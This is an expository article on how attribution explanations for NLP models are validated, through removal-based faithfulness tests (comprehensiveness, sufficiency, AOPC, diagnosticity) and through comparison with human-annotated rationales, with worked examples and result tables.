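# Validating attribution-based explanations in NLP with automatic tests and human annotation

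## What an attribution explanation is and what it means to validate one

An attribution-based explanation in natural language processing (NLP) gives each word of an input text a score, its attribution, for how much it contributed to a single prediction of a model. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map over the text or marks only the words with the highest scores, and the set of marked words is called a highlight. Developers use these explanations to look for faults in a model, and users consult them before accepting its output. Both uses depend on the scores being right in some sense. Validating an explanation means checking whether they are, which is hard because "right" has several senses and nobody can look up the true scores for a large neural network.

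The simplest setting is a text classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. A filter for personal attacks on Wikipedia is a good example. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, gathered over 100,000 comments that crowd workers had labelled, and trained a classifier that did about as well as three crowd workers combined. Consider two comments that such a filter might receive:

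- "You are an idiot, stop editing this page" (an attack)
- "Makes sense. Have a good one" (no attack)

The first comment is invented, and the second is a real one that *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses as a problem case. Suppose the filter gives the first a 0.97 probability of being an attack and the second 0.03. In the first, most people would expect a large score on "idiot", perhaps some score on "You are", and almost none on "page". In the second, it is hard to say which word should get the highest score.

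### Where the scores come from

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of input feature i to the output F(x), relative to a baseline input x′. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For text, the baseline can be an input in which each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, is replaced with zeros.

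The cheapest scores come from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one nudges an input number. Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole change in the output. A comment with five insults could put a filter in the same position, since one insult fewer would hardly alter the probability. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

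IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs on the input and the baseline.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME removes random sets of words from the text, records the model's probability for each altered version, and fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present. Versions close to the original count for more in the fit. The explanation is the linear model's weights, which the user can limit to a handful of words. Weights can be negative, as in the paper's medical illustration, where "sneeze" and "headache"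 count towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to the features of an input, which for text means the words. A word's score is the change in the output when one adds the word to a subset S of the other words, averaged over all subsets with weights that depend on their size:

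φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Suppose a filter gives an empty comment an attack probability of 0.1, and any comment with "idiot", "moron" or both a probability of 0.9. Deleting either insult from a comment that has both changes nothing, so a method that deletes one word at a time would score both at zero. The Shapley calculation credits each insult with 0.8 when it is added first and 0 when the other is already there, for an average of 0.4. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, and a 50-word comment has more than a quadrillion subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee also proved that a LIME-style regression recovers the Shapley values with a particular weighting of the altered inputs and no complexity penalty.

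Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

Many networks compute attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one and set how much each word's representation counts in the next step of the computation. To test whether these weights can be read as attributions, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradients in a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one negative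 review, the weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace could construct quite different weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment treats each weight as independent of the parameters that compute it. The dispute was largely about what an explanation has to do, and none of the methods so far can answer that question.

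The last family of methods builds the highlight into the model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses one network to select a short part of the text and another to predict from that part alone. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) made such models easier to train. An ordinary classifier first scores the words by attention or gradients, a simple rule keeps the top-scoring words, and a separate classifier learns from those words only. Jain and colleagues call the resulting highlights faithful by construction, and the design does ensure that no word outside the highlight reaches the final classifier.

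That guarantee does not cover why the selector picked those words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the selector could choose a class itself and encode it for the classifier, for instance by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another. To test this possibility, they trained another network to predict these models' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a news task with four topics, it scored between 35 and 42 percent, where chance is 25 percent. They note that this does not prove that the final classifiers used the positions, only that the design allows it.

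All these families remain in use. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that researchers have recently adapted them to generative language models, whose output is many words long.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

People who call an attribution good may mean that it is faithful, plausible or useful. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by the explanation's overlap with human rationales, which are the words an annotator marks as the reason for a label. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is how much the explanation helps people with tasks such as predicting the model's behaviour or catching its errors.

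*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi et al., 2020) distinguishes explanations from evidence. An explanation is specific to a particular model, and there is no true explanation to compare it with. Evidence is specific to the task. It lets a reader verify the label quickly, and it can be compared with what people marked. The paper gives the example of the review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", which a classifier labels as negative. Horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films, so a model can learn to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review. If it did, a faithful attribution would have to give "horror" a high score. But no expert would mark that word as evidence that the reviewer disliked the film; they would mark "lacks cohesion".

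The highlight on "horror" does little for a reader who wants to check that the review is negative, but it shows a developer that the model penalises a genre. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this with a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on unseen examples. LIME put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The highlights were worthless as evidence about religion but very useful as a warning not to trust the classifier.

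Conversely, an explanation can be useful, at least in principle, without reflecting how the system reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece that set the terms for much of the later work, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe an imaginary system whose heat map highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the heat map than without it, because highlighted punctuation is a sign of a mistake.

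From cases like these, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be evaluated separately and without human judgment. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human labels are also unsuitable because they record what the model should have done, while an explanation method should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. As the punctuation example shows, better performance by users is not proof of faithfulness either. Confusing the two properties does the most harm when an explanation is convincing but unfaithful. A judge who reads such an explanation alongside a prediction of reoffending may be worse off than one with no explanation at all.

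This argument is persuasive about faithfulness, but it gives no reason to think plausibility is unimportant. A moderator who has to decide within seconds whether a comment breaks the rules needs evidence in Pruthi and colleagues' sense, and the words that people mark are a sensible standard for judging that evidence. Current work still measures the two properties separately. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, for example, measures plausibility against human rationales and faithfulness by changes in the model's output.

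Jacovi and Goldberg also claim that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates what a model does, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. A critic who looks long enough will always find a counterexample, and much of the literature up to 2020 consisted of such counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and ask instead when a method is faithful enough to use. The answer might differ by task, so that a method works for film reviews but not for question answering, or by region of the input space, so that it is reliable only for some texts.

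*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a formal definition, in which an attribution is faithful only relative to a given model, a family of interventions (controlled changes to the input, such as masking a word) and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a score of 0.6 on "idiot" means that masking the word should lower the attack probability by between 0.55 and 0.65. The model must also have been trained on such altered inputs, because otherwise its outputs on them prove little. The definition makes the degree of faithfulness explicit, but an attribution can pass for masking and fail for some other change, and the researcher chooses the interventions. Sun (2026) judged that faithfulness remains an "open validation problem", because the available tests rest on different assumptions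 and can lead to different conclusions.

### Two senses of "negative"

The word "negative" has two meanings in this field. A negative prediction, like a negative medical test, means that the thing sought is absent, such as an attack in a comment, a symptom in a clinical note, or a violation in a legal file. A prediction of negative sentiment means that disapproval is present, and the text usually contains words that express it, such as "lacks cohesion" or "what a waste of time".

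How much text people highlight as a rationale can depend on the label. In the Wikipedia data that Carton and colleagues analysed in 2020, annotators had to highlight personal attacks. Their highlights cover about 35 percent of the words in attacking comments and under 5 percent in the others. In a collection of film reviews, by contrast, highlights are of similar length in positive and negative reviews. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, designed an attack filter to highlight little or nothing in comments that contain no attack. The best highlight for a comment such as "Makes sense. Have a good one" may therefore be an empty one, which is a problem for tests that remove or compare highlighted words.

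### Five views on how to validate

Researchers who agree on these definitions still disagree about what counts as a successful check. Some hold that an explanation should be checked only against the model, by removing the highlighted words and measuring how much the model's probabilities change. Others compare the highlighted words with human rationales, because they think a good explanation should pick out the words that justify the label. Others test whether people who see the explanation do anything better than people who do not. Still others build test cases in which they already know what the model relies on, for example by planting a word in the training data that gives away the label, and check whether the attribution identifies it. Sceptics argue that none of these methods, in their current form, shows that an attribution is faithful.

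## First view: test the explanation on the model by removing words

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so on this view only the model's behaviour can settle whether an explanation is faithful. A heat map amounts to a claim that some words mattered more to the output than others. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one can "stress test" such a claim by erasing words. Erasing the highest-scoring words should change the decision, while erasing the lowest-scoring words should not.

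A good argument for keeping people out of the test comes from image recognition. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) discuss a picture of a handwritten 3. A heat map that covers the whole digit does not explain why the classifier chose 3 rather than 8 or 9, even though it looks reasonable. Part of the evidence is the missing strokes on the left, so a good heat map may have to highlight blank background. Anyone who judged heat maps by how neatly they outline the digit would count that as an error. Samek and colleagues therefore used the classifier's own output, rather than human judgment, to evaluate heat maps. By the same reasoning, if deleting "horror" from a film review makes a classifier much less likely to label it negative, the word mattered to the classifier, even if an annotator would not have marked it.

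The test also needs no annotation, so a developer can run it on any text the model receives, including texts the model gets wrong, where an accurate explanation matters most.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard version of the test comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets that range from film reviews to reports of medical trials. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x. Let r be the highlight, and x \ r the text without it. Then:

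comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = 1 − [m(x) − m(r)]

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is high if the model keeps its confidence when it receives only the highlighted words. In DeYoung and colleagues' own formula, sufficiency is just the drop in the square brackets, so a lower value is better. Subtracting the drop from 1 makes higher values better for both measures.

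In this invented example, a filter gives the earlier comment, "You are an idiot, stop editing this page", an attack probability of 0.94, and the explanation highlights "idiot". Without that word the probability is 0.21, so comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.21 = 0.73. With "idiot" alone the probability is 0.88, a drop of 0.06, so sufficiency is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. A rival explanation highlights "page". The probability is 0.93 without "page" and 0.12 with "page" alone, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.18. Both scores favor the first explanation, and comparing them doesn't require a person to judge which words are insulting.

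Describing a highlight requires both scores. In a comment with both "idiot" and "moron", where either word is enough to trigger the filter, a highlight on "idiot" alone has perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero. The reverse can happen if a filter reacts to "idiot" only when "you" also appears, so that it does not flag people who call themselves idiots. Removing "idiot" would clear the comment, but "idiot" on its own would not trigger the filter. In both cases, each word's effect depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of words' contributions among the assumptions behind heat maps, but decline to endorse it.

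Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means the model became more confident without the highlighted words. That would be odd if those words were the reason for its prediction.

Both formulas require a definite set of words, but most attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many of the top words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues first set this number to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This relies on human annotation, but only to set the number of words. Their other solution is to remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and average the results.

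Averaging gives a higher score to a ranking that puts the important words first. In another example with invented numbers, two rankings order the words of a 100-word comment. With the first ranking, the attack probability falls by 0.10, 0.45, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 at the five cut-offs, an average of 0.56. With the second, it falls by 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80, an average of 0.33. A single test at 50 percent would score both rankings the same, because the drop there is 0.80 for each.

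### AOPC, log-odds and decision flips

The averaged score is a form of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues introduced for images. They divided each image into small squares, replaced the squares with random pixel values in the order of the heat map, and recorded the classifier's score f after each step. For L steps,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L,

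where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. If one plots the score against the number of steps, a good heat map produces a curve that falls steeply at the start, which leaves a large area above it. ERASER's version uses the five cut-offs in place of single steps. Its formula also counts the untouched text as a step with a drop of zero, which shrinks all scores by the same proportion.

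Papers use the name AOPC for different calculations. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) averages the drop over removals of the top one to ten words. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) removes a fixed percentage of the words once and reports the drop. AOPC figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same removal schedule.

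That second paper also reports log-odds, a measure that replaces the difference between the two probabilities with the logarithm of their ratio:

log-odds = average of log [ m(x \ r) / m(x) ]

Despite its name, the log-odds formula uses probabilities rather than odds. Lower values are better. For the attack comment, it gives log(0.21 / 0.94), or about −1.5. Log-odds and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of removals differently. A fall from 0.95 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.05 both give a comprehensiveness of 0.45, but the log-odds are −0.64 for the first and −2.30 for the second, because the second removal left only a tenth of the original probability.

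A decision flip is a cruder measure, but easier to explain to a user. It is the share of words one has to remove, starting from the top of the ranking, to change the predicted class. A lower share is better. In the attack comment, removing "idiot" is enough because it lowers the score to 0.21, which is below one half. The share is therefore one word out of eight, or 0.125.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used decision flips to test attention weights in networks that classify reviews and online questions. They deleted weights inside the network instead of words in the text. In 84 to 90 percent of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither deleting the largest weight nor deleting a random one changed the decision. This surprised them because these networks usually weigh ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences often each contain enough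 evidence for the decision. When they kept deleting weights until the decision flipped, ranking by attention took fewer deletions than a random order but often more than ranking by gradients. For ten of the 16 models that blend each word with its context, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than attention in more than half of the test cases.

### Why a random highlight is the baseline

A drop in probability means little by itself. Deleting a fifth of the words from almost any text will change a classifier's output, partly because the gaps make the text unlike the classifier's training texts. To measure how much of the drop is due to the choice of words, one has to compare it with the drop from deleting the same number of words at random.

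The test has included a random-order control from the start. Samek and colleagues compared every heat map with a random order, and on one of their three image collections the gradient-based heat maps did worse than random. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) extended the control to text, averaging random deletion over ten runs. It also tests documents that the classifier got wrong by deleting the lowest-scoring words first. Accuracy should rise if those words counted against the correct class.

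DeYoung and colleagues' results show how much the baseline matters. The table gives averaged scores for three of their datasets, with sufficiency converted so that higher is better. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against source texts. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Scores from | Film reviews: comp. / suff. | FEVER: comp. / suff. | e-SNLI: comp. / suff. |
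|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.99 | 0.44 / 0.61 |
| Gradients | 0.14 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.53 |
| Attention | 0.13 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.11 / 0.42 |
| Random | 0.06 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.88 | 0.08 / 0.51 |

On FEVER, random words match attention's seemingly excellent sufficiency of 0.88. On e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than random on comprehensiveness and clearly worse on sufficiency. LIME beats the random baseline in every column.

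The strongest support for the first view comes from another of the seven datasets, where the task is to determine from a report of a medical trial whether a treatment had an effect. Attention matched the human rationales far better than the other methods, scoring 0.506 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.016 for gradients and 0.014 for random scores. But removing the words that attention ranked highest had no effect on the model's confidence (−0.002), while removing those that gradients ranked highest had a small effect (0.046). Attention would therefore have been rated the best explanation based on agreement with people, even though the model apparently did not need the words it ranked highest. This is limited evidence, since the classifier was poor and all the effects were small.

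The random highlight must also be the same size as the real one. Sun compares explanations that mark single words with explanations that mark whole spans, which cover more text. To make the scores comparable, Sun removes the same number of words for both types of explanation and for the random baseline. The same problem affects "soft" versions of the test, which delete each word with a probability that depends on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method with higher scores overall can do better simply because more of the text survives.

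### Which measure is best at spotting a random explanation

The measures often give conflicting results. For example, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four attribution methods to explain a classifier's prediction for the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first by decision flips and last by sufficiency.

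To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity. Let u and v be two explanations of the same prediction, where u is the more faithful. The diagnosticity of a measure F is the probability that F also ranks u above v:

D(F) = P( F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v )

It is hard to find pairs for which we already know which explanation is more faithful. Chan and colleagues got around this by taking u from a real attribution method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and giving v random scores. The random scores don't depend on the model, so u is very likely to be more faithful. They also proved that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate of D(F) is off by at most ε.

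They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and two kinds of classifier. The classifiers were BERT, a transformer that represents each word in the context of the whole text, and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). They also counted how many model runs it takes to score one explanation. Two of their six measures are correlations. The first correlates each word's score with the probability after removing that word. The second, monotonicity, adds words back from the least to the most important and tests whether the probability rises along with the scores.

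| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with probability | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of words | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word only | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The bottom row looks worse than guessing because ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom flips a decision, so the real and the random explanation usually both score zero. The other flip measure has a milder form of the same problem, because it ignores changes in probability that don't flip the decision. It also works poorly when the model would predict the same class for an empty text, since a flip is then unlikely however good the explanation is. This is a problem for comments that contain no attack.

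Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best because they register partial changes and need only five runs of the model. Monotonicity is nearly as diagnostic, but the number of runs it needs grows with the length of the text and averages 193 on the longer film reviews. Chan and colleagues suggest that comprehensiveness did especially well on BERT because each word's representation depends on all the others, so deleting the important words disrupts the representations of the rest.

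A diagnosticity of about 76 percent means that in roughly one pair out of four, comprehensiveness does not rank the real explanation above random scores. Averaged over thousands of texts, it can still distinguish a working method from random scores. But it is a weak basis for judging a single explanation, and this result does not show that it can distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. Several of the real explanations also came from methods that delete words, which may inflate the diagnosticity of removal measures.

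Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, applied diagnosticity to explanations that a language model writes in sentences. Random text would not work as the unfaithful explanation, so they edited facts stored in the models. For example, they edited one model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. Both models answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so each model's explanation is unfaithful to the other. None of the seven measures they tested was reliably better than chance. These measures differ from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the result does not directly apply to those two. But here too, measures with continuous scores were more diagnostic than those with yes-or-no scores.

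### Removal tests for generated text

A classifier outputs one probability per class, so it is obvious what to measure. When a language model answers a prompt with a paragraph, researchers first have to decide what counts as a changed output.

The simplest solution is to keep the original answer fixed. One removes part of the prompt, feeds the model its original answer piece by piece, and records the probability it now gives to each piece. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) takes the average log-probability over the T tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer:

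L(S) = (1/T) × Σₜ log P(rₜ | Q, S, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Here Q is the question, S is the part of the context left in place, and rₜ is the t-th token. An attribution's score is how much L falls after its top segments are removed. In one comparison, removing three segments lowered L by 0.92 with the paper's own method and by 0.11 with random segments. This means the typical token kept about 40 percent of its probability with the paper's method and 90 percent with random segments.

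Other papers use similar tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) blanks out the prompt's sentences one by one in order of their scores and measures the area under the falling curve. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) looks only at the next token and applies both of ERASER's tests, which it calls "disruption" and "recovery", to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

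Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so researchers have to get the model to write a new answer and compare it with the old one. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do this for whole sentences in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They gave a model a list of facts about a person and told it to write a biography from these facts alone. They then chose one sentence of the biography and used an attribution method to select the facts behind it. The model wrote two more biographies, one from the selected facts and one from all the other facts. If the selection is right, only the first should still contain the chosen sentence in some form. The score is how much of the sentence survives in the first biography minus how much survives in the second.

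Rezaee and colleagues measured survival in three ways. Their preferred measure uses a separate model to judge whether the new text entails the old sentence. Another is the cosine similarity between the old sentence and the new sentence closest to it in meaning. The last uses the probability of the old sentence, for models where it is available. The table shows the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

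| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues' trained interpreter | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Random | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.18 |

The results depend heavily on the measure. Simple word matching is far ahead on probability and behind both LIME and the interpreter on entailment, although it selected the same facts each time. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because the original sentence often repeats the wording of the facts, and a measure that tracks exact wording favours methods that do the same. The gaps in the random row are negative, probably because a random selection of a few facts leaves out most of the useful ones, so a gap of zero is better than chance.

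Removing even well-chosen facts had limited effects. On the entailment measure, the sentence's survival score never fell below 0.42 for any method that works without access to the model's internals. Rezaee and colleagues explain this by the model's memory. A language model can still write that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw after her birthplace is deleted from a list of facts, despite the instruction to use only the list. The entailment measure may add to the effect because it excludes the option that the new text neither supports nor contradicts the sentence, so a biography that just leaves out the birthplace can still get a middling score. The probability measure corrects for memory by subtracting what the model can do with an empty prompt, and on that measure the survival score for word matching fell to 0.20.

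Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, treat a model's memory as a problem for the removal test itself. Suppose that a passage of software documentation supports the model's answer, but the model had already learned the same fact in training. Removing the passage changes nothing, so an attribution method that works by removal scores it near zero. A removal test will then confirm that score, because it also relies on removing the passage. The score is right if the question is whether the model needed the passage, but wrong if the question is whether a user needs it to verify the answer. Trinh and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably once a model had trained on the relevant material. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the rankings before and after training was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical.

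Their remedy is to count correct answers instead of probabilities, using a model that has not trained on the material. Suppose such a model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly without any context and 80 percent with all of it, a gain of 40 points. With only the top-ranked passages it scores 70 percent, so these passages recover 30 of the 40 points, for a sufficiency of 0.75. With everything except those passages it scores 60 percent, a loss of 20 of the 40 points, for a necessity of 0.5. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best method's single top passage scored 0.50 for sufficiency and 0.75 for necessity, while another method's scored 0.46 and 0.06. Sufficiency alone would barely have distinguished the two methods. The remedy requires a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, which users of commercial models rarely have.

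## Second view: compare the explanation with words that people mark

A removal test can show that a word mattered to a model, but not whether it was a good reason for the decision. The classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity relied on "Posting", so a highlight on that word could earn a high comprehensiveness score. People can see this fault only by comparing the highlight with what they would accept as evidence of religious views. The second view measures how well highlights match human rationales.

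*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, uses human rationales in this way to look for the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. High accuracy doesn't rule it out, and Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, show a hateful post for which a classifier with 84.8 percent accuracy had an explanation they call unreasonable. Such an explanation could mean that the model relies on the wrong words, or that the attribution misidentifies the words it relies on.

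A more basic argument is that explanations are for people, such as the moderator who has to see quickly which words break the rules. Resck and colleagues agree with those who think that when two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable because people understand it better.

Human rationales are also reusable. They don't depend on any model, so researchers can score new models and attribution methods against them for years. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed having annotators highlight the evidence for each label in order to train classifiers on fewer examples, rather than to evaluate explanations. More than a decade later, DeYoung and colleagues included film reviews from this line of work in their benchmark.

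### How annotators produce rationales

Researchers can ask annotators to mark enough text to support the label, or to mark all the evidence. The original film review annotators did not have to be exhaustive, and their marks cover 7 to 9 percent of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark everything, the share rose to 19 percent. For reports of medical trials it rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent, but a medical professional needed about half an hour per document. If annotators stopped once they had enough, an explanation loses points for highlighting further valid evidence.

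Annotators may mark single words, phrases or whole sentences. In most of the benchmark's datasets they mark sentences, while in the film reviews they mark phrases. In e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, the average marked passage is under two words long. The e-SNLI rules also limited where annotators could mark words. For a contradiction, they had to highlight words in both sentences, but for a neutral pair they could only highlight words in the second.

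Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much such details matter. They gave crowd workers 100 short texts from film reviews with seven sets of instructions. Workers asked to mark the words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label marked 21 percent of the words. Workers who saw sample annotations with long phrases marked 45 percent. Stop words such as "the" and "is" made up 28 percent of the words marked by this second group, compared with 10 percent in the first. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement between annotators, while sample annotations did not improve agreement.

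These differences were large enough to change which attribution method matched the annotators better. Chiang and Lee measured this match with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Integrated gradients scored 0.47 and plain gradients 0.42 against the rationales from the removal instruction, but plain gradients scored higher against the long-phrase rationales, 0.41 to 0.34. A study that uses only one set of rationales could therefore find either method more plausible, depending on the set.

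The choice of workers matters too. When a question-answering task was open to workers with an approval rate above 80 percent, about 17 percent of submissions had no words marked, although the instructions said that such work would be rejected. With a threshold of 95 percent, this fell to 1.7 percent, but some workers still marked only the first word, or scattered stop words and punctuation.

Most projects tell annotators the correct label and ask which words support it, so annotators may have to justify a label they disagree with. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) avoids this by having people from six demographic groups choose their own label and then mark all the words they saw as evidence for it.

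*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a widely used hate speech dataset, follows the usual procedure. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with many hateful posts. Mathew and colleagues used a pilot task to narrow 621 crowd workers down to 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. Two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified the label, but only in hateful and offensive posts. Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same workers do both steps but could not always do so.

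The workers highlighted about 5.5 of the 23.4 words in an average post. Two workers' highlights overlapped by 0.54, where 1 would mean identical highlights, while random highlights overlapped by 0.36. That baseline looks too high, because two random picks of five words from a 23-word post overlap by only about 0.13 on average. Agreement therefore probably exceeds chance by more than the difference between 0.54 and 0.36.

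Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' highlights for each post, so that a word marked by two of three annotators scored two thirds, and then rescaled the scores to add up to one. A model can then learn to match its attention weights to these scores. A majority vote, which keeps a word if more than half of the annotators marked it, is simpler and more common.

### Token F1, IoU F1 and AUPRC

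DeYoung and colleagues set out the three measures that most later papers use. Suppose an annotator marks the first four words of "You are an idiot, stop editing this page", and an explanation highlights "an idiot, stop". Two words, "an" and "idiot", are in both sets.

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the highlighted words that the annotator also marked, with recall, the share of the annotator's words that the explanation found:

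precision = 2/3, recall = 2/4

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set:

IoU = 2/5 = 0.40

IoU F1 counts a highlight as a match if its IoU with a human rationale is above 0.5, then calculates the F1 score from matches instead of words. Here there is no match, so IoU F1 is 0. If the explanation had also highlighted "are", the two sets would share three of five words. Token F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.75, but IoU F1 would jump from 0 to 1.

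For a single text, token F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the only real difference between the two measures is the threshold. A highlight counts as a match only if its token F1 is above two thirds.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is used for methods that score every word, and doesn't require choosing a highlight length. To compute it, one highlights only the top-scoring word, then lowers the cut-off step by step until the whole text is highlighted, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area is 1 if every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one.

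An AUPRC score is hard to interpret without a random baseline, because even a random ranking scores well if people marked much of the text. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, giving words random scores produces an AUPRC of 0.074 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and 0.594 on a set of common-sense questions. On the latter, gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544) did worse than random.

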